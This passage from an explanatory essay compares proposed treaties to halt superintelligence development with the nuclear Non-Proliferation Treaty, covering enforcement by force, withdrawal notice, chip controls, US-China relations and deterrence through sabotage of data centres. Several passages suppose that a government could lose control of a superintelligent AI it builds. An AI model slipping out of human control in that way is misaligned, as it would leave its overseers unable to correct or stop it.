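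The draft avoids deadlock by allowing force. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, a member may sabotage or bomb the project once other means have failed. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Israel and the United States had no such permission to use force when they bombed Iran's plants in 2025. A treaty that grants it would have stronger enforcement than the NPT, but it would let whichever government was willing to act judge whether force was justified.

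Technology might offer a better way to enforce an agreement on AI. Some researchers want signatories to hold digital "keys" to one another's data centres, so that any of them could shut down a violator's data centres by withholding its key, without a vote. Nobody has anything comparable for a centrifuge plant. Finke hopes for such a system but assumes in his analysis that it will not exist, in which case the main reason to comply is the damage that a breach would do to a state's reputation. Scher and colleagues, writing in 2025, cite an estimate that chip controls able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They had seen little progress in the previous year.

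### Notice measured in months, training in hours

The three months' notice that the NPT requires for withdrawal is already too short when a state has a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The problem would be worse for an agreement on AI, because a data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's proposed limit on training compute in about three hours.

Scher and colleagues accept that a state could break out quickly as long as chips exist. They considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, after which a cheating state might need a decade or more to rebuild, but rejected the idea because it would also end safe uses of AI. Instead, they propose that a withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips before it leaves. It could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence.

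This term closes the gap that let North Korea keep what it had built as a member, but it is also the one a departing government would be least likely to honour. NPT members have never agreed on a binding way to recover equipment from states that leave. If the United States or China were leaving, the council would need that government's consent to decide where its chips should go.

Finke suggests a notice period of only four months because he is worried about a different danger, that a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. Members would need to be able to leave before it was finished. The quickest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so a longer notice period could trap members in the treaty while an outsider overtook them. No single notice period can both let members leave in time when they have a good reason,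 as Finke's is meant to, and protect the others from members who leave for a bad one, as MIRI's is meant to.

It matters more whether foreign inspectors stay on site throughout the notice period and whether anyone can switch the chips off. North Korea expelled foreign inspectors before it announced its withdrawal.

### Promises from the same governments

Any serious AI treaty would need the United States, which left the 2015 nuclear deal while Iran was complying with it. It would also need China, which has shielded North Korea and Iran from the Security Council. Scher and colleagues expect each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so their draft lets both governments run their own checks and gives them everything the inspectors collect.

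In September 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, and compared it with the deal that Reagan and Gorbachev reached in the 1980s, presumably the INF Treaty. That treaty is a mixed precedent, because it worked while inspections lasted but Russia apparently broke it after they ended. An AI treaty should therefore keep its inspections for as long as it is in force.

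Trump responded to such calls by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Common Dreams. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, supports slowing down in certain ways but said the hardest question was what to do if China did not honour a slowdown. Chang Jun Yan, who teaches military studies in Singapore, called a deal between Washington and Beijing "next to impossible" because both treat AI as a core security interest.

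Small agreements are more likely, and the United States and China have made some progress towards them. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes an effort by experts from both countries to build on that principle. *US & China Just Agreed On Something*, from the newsletter Prompt Guy (2026), reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that he had proposed to China a system for reporting AI incidents that affect national security. It also reports that the two sides agreed to set up a regular dialogue. None of these steps restricts what either country can build, but if a government broke a modest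 promise, others would learn that it was unreliable before they depended on it for a bigger one.

### Deterrence in place of a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, expect rivals to restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they describe "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. They argue that the great powers are already in this position. They also want governments to track advanced chips, as they do fissile material, to keep them from terrorists and hostile states.

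Attacking a rival's data centres to stop its AI work would require no agreement or trust, but the nuclear record gives reasons for doubt. Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor seems to have spurred Iraq's secret programme, and the strikes on Iran left inspectors unable to find its uranium. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear programmes only in states without nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have them, so attacking a data centre in either country would carry a far greater risk of war.

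Deterrence also makes inspections harder to accept, because inspections can show an enemy where to strike, as in Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq. Under the MIRI draft, states would gather their chips into a limited number of declared sites, partly so that others could disable them if necessary. A government that signed would give its rivals a list of targets. The plants at Natanz and Fordow were on the IAEA's list when they were bombed.

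### Would a leaky treaty be worth having?

The NPT failed to stop four states, counting North Korea, from getting nuclear weapons, but it probably slowed some others. Some people would accept a similar result with AI. Scher and colleagues think that even a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially, though they doubt it would be enough. Delay may be more valuable for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Freezing North Korea's plutonium production for eight years only postponed its arsenal, while researchers could use eight years without more powerful AI to learn how to control it. That is speculation, since nobody knows how long the research would take.

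MIRI itself does not think a treaty as leaky as the NPT would be good enough. Scher and colleagues liken the creation of a single superintelligence, by anyone, to a full-scale nuclear war. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country might need a couple of years.

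Critics of the nuclear comparison say that AI is too valuable to give up, because a better system could strengthen both an army and an economy, while a bomb has no economic use. In the cheating model used earlier for the NPT, tripling the value of successful cheating from 10 to 30 raises the chance of timely detection needed to deter it from 40 to 67 per cent. Detection of small hidden sites is unlikely to be that reliable.

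But that assumes the cheat could control the AI it built. If MIRI is right, the winner of the race would die with everyone else. Whether a government could control such an AI is the main disagreement behind the others. Governments never doubted that a nuclear bomb would be useful to its owner, so they needed inspections and penalties to stay out of the race. A government that feared losing control of its own AI would need little persuading to stop, and would mostly want proof that others had stopped too. Trump's remarks suggest that the US government does not share that fear. Burnham seems to, at least in part, though his AI Security Institute calls itself "highly uncertain" about whether humans will lose control of AI.

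The other objection is that AI is easy to copy, because a finished model is a file. The podcaster Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing such files from American companies. Enriched uranium can't be copied, and its owner notices when it is stolen. Many developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and no inspector can recall those.

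Copying can also support the case for restraint. Chinese developers learn from American ones by imitating their methods and training on the output of their models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so the United States could probably regulate on its own without losing its lead. The argument covers only the next year or two, and it would fail if Chinese developers learned to advance without a leader to follow.

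The ease of copying AI systems matters most for the timing of a treaty. The NPT took effect 25 years after the first nuclear explosion and could still limit the spread of the bomb, because each new nuclear state had to make its own bomb material. Once someone had trained a dangerous AI, others could run copies of it on far fewer chips than the training took. Scher and colleagues therefore want the halt to begin before such a system exists. If it began later, inspectors would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be much more intrusive.
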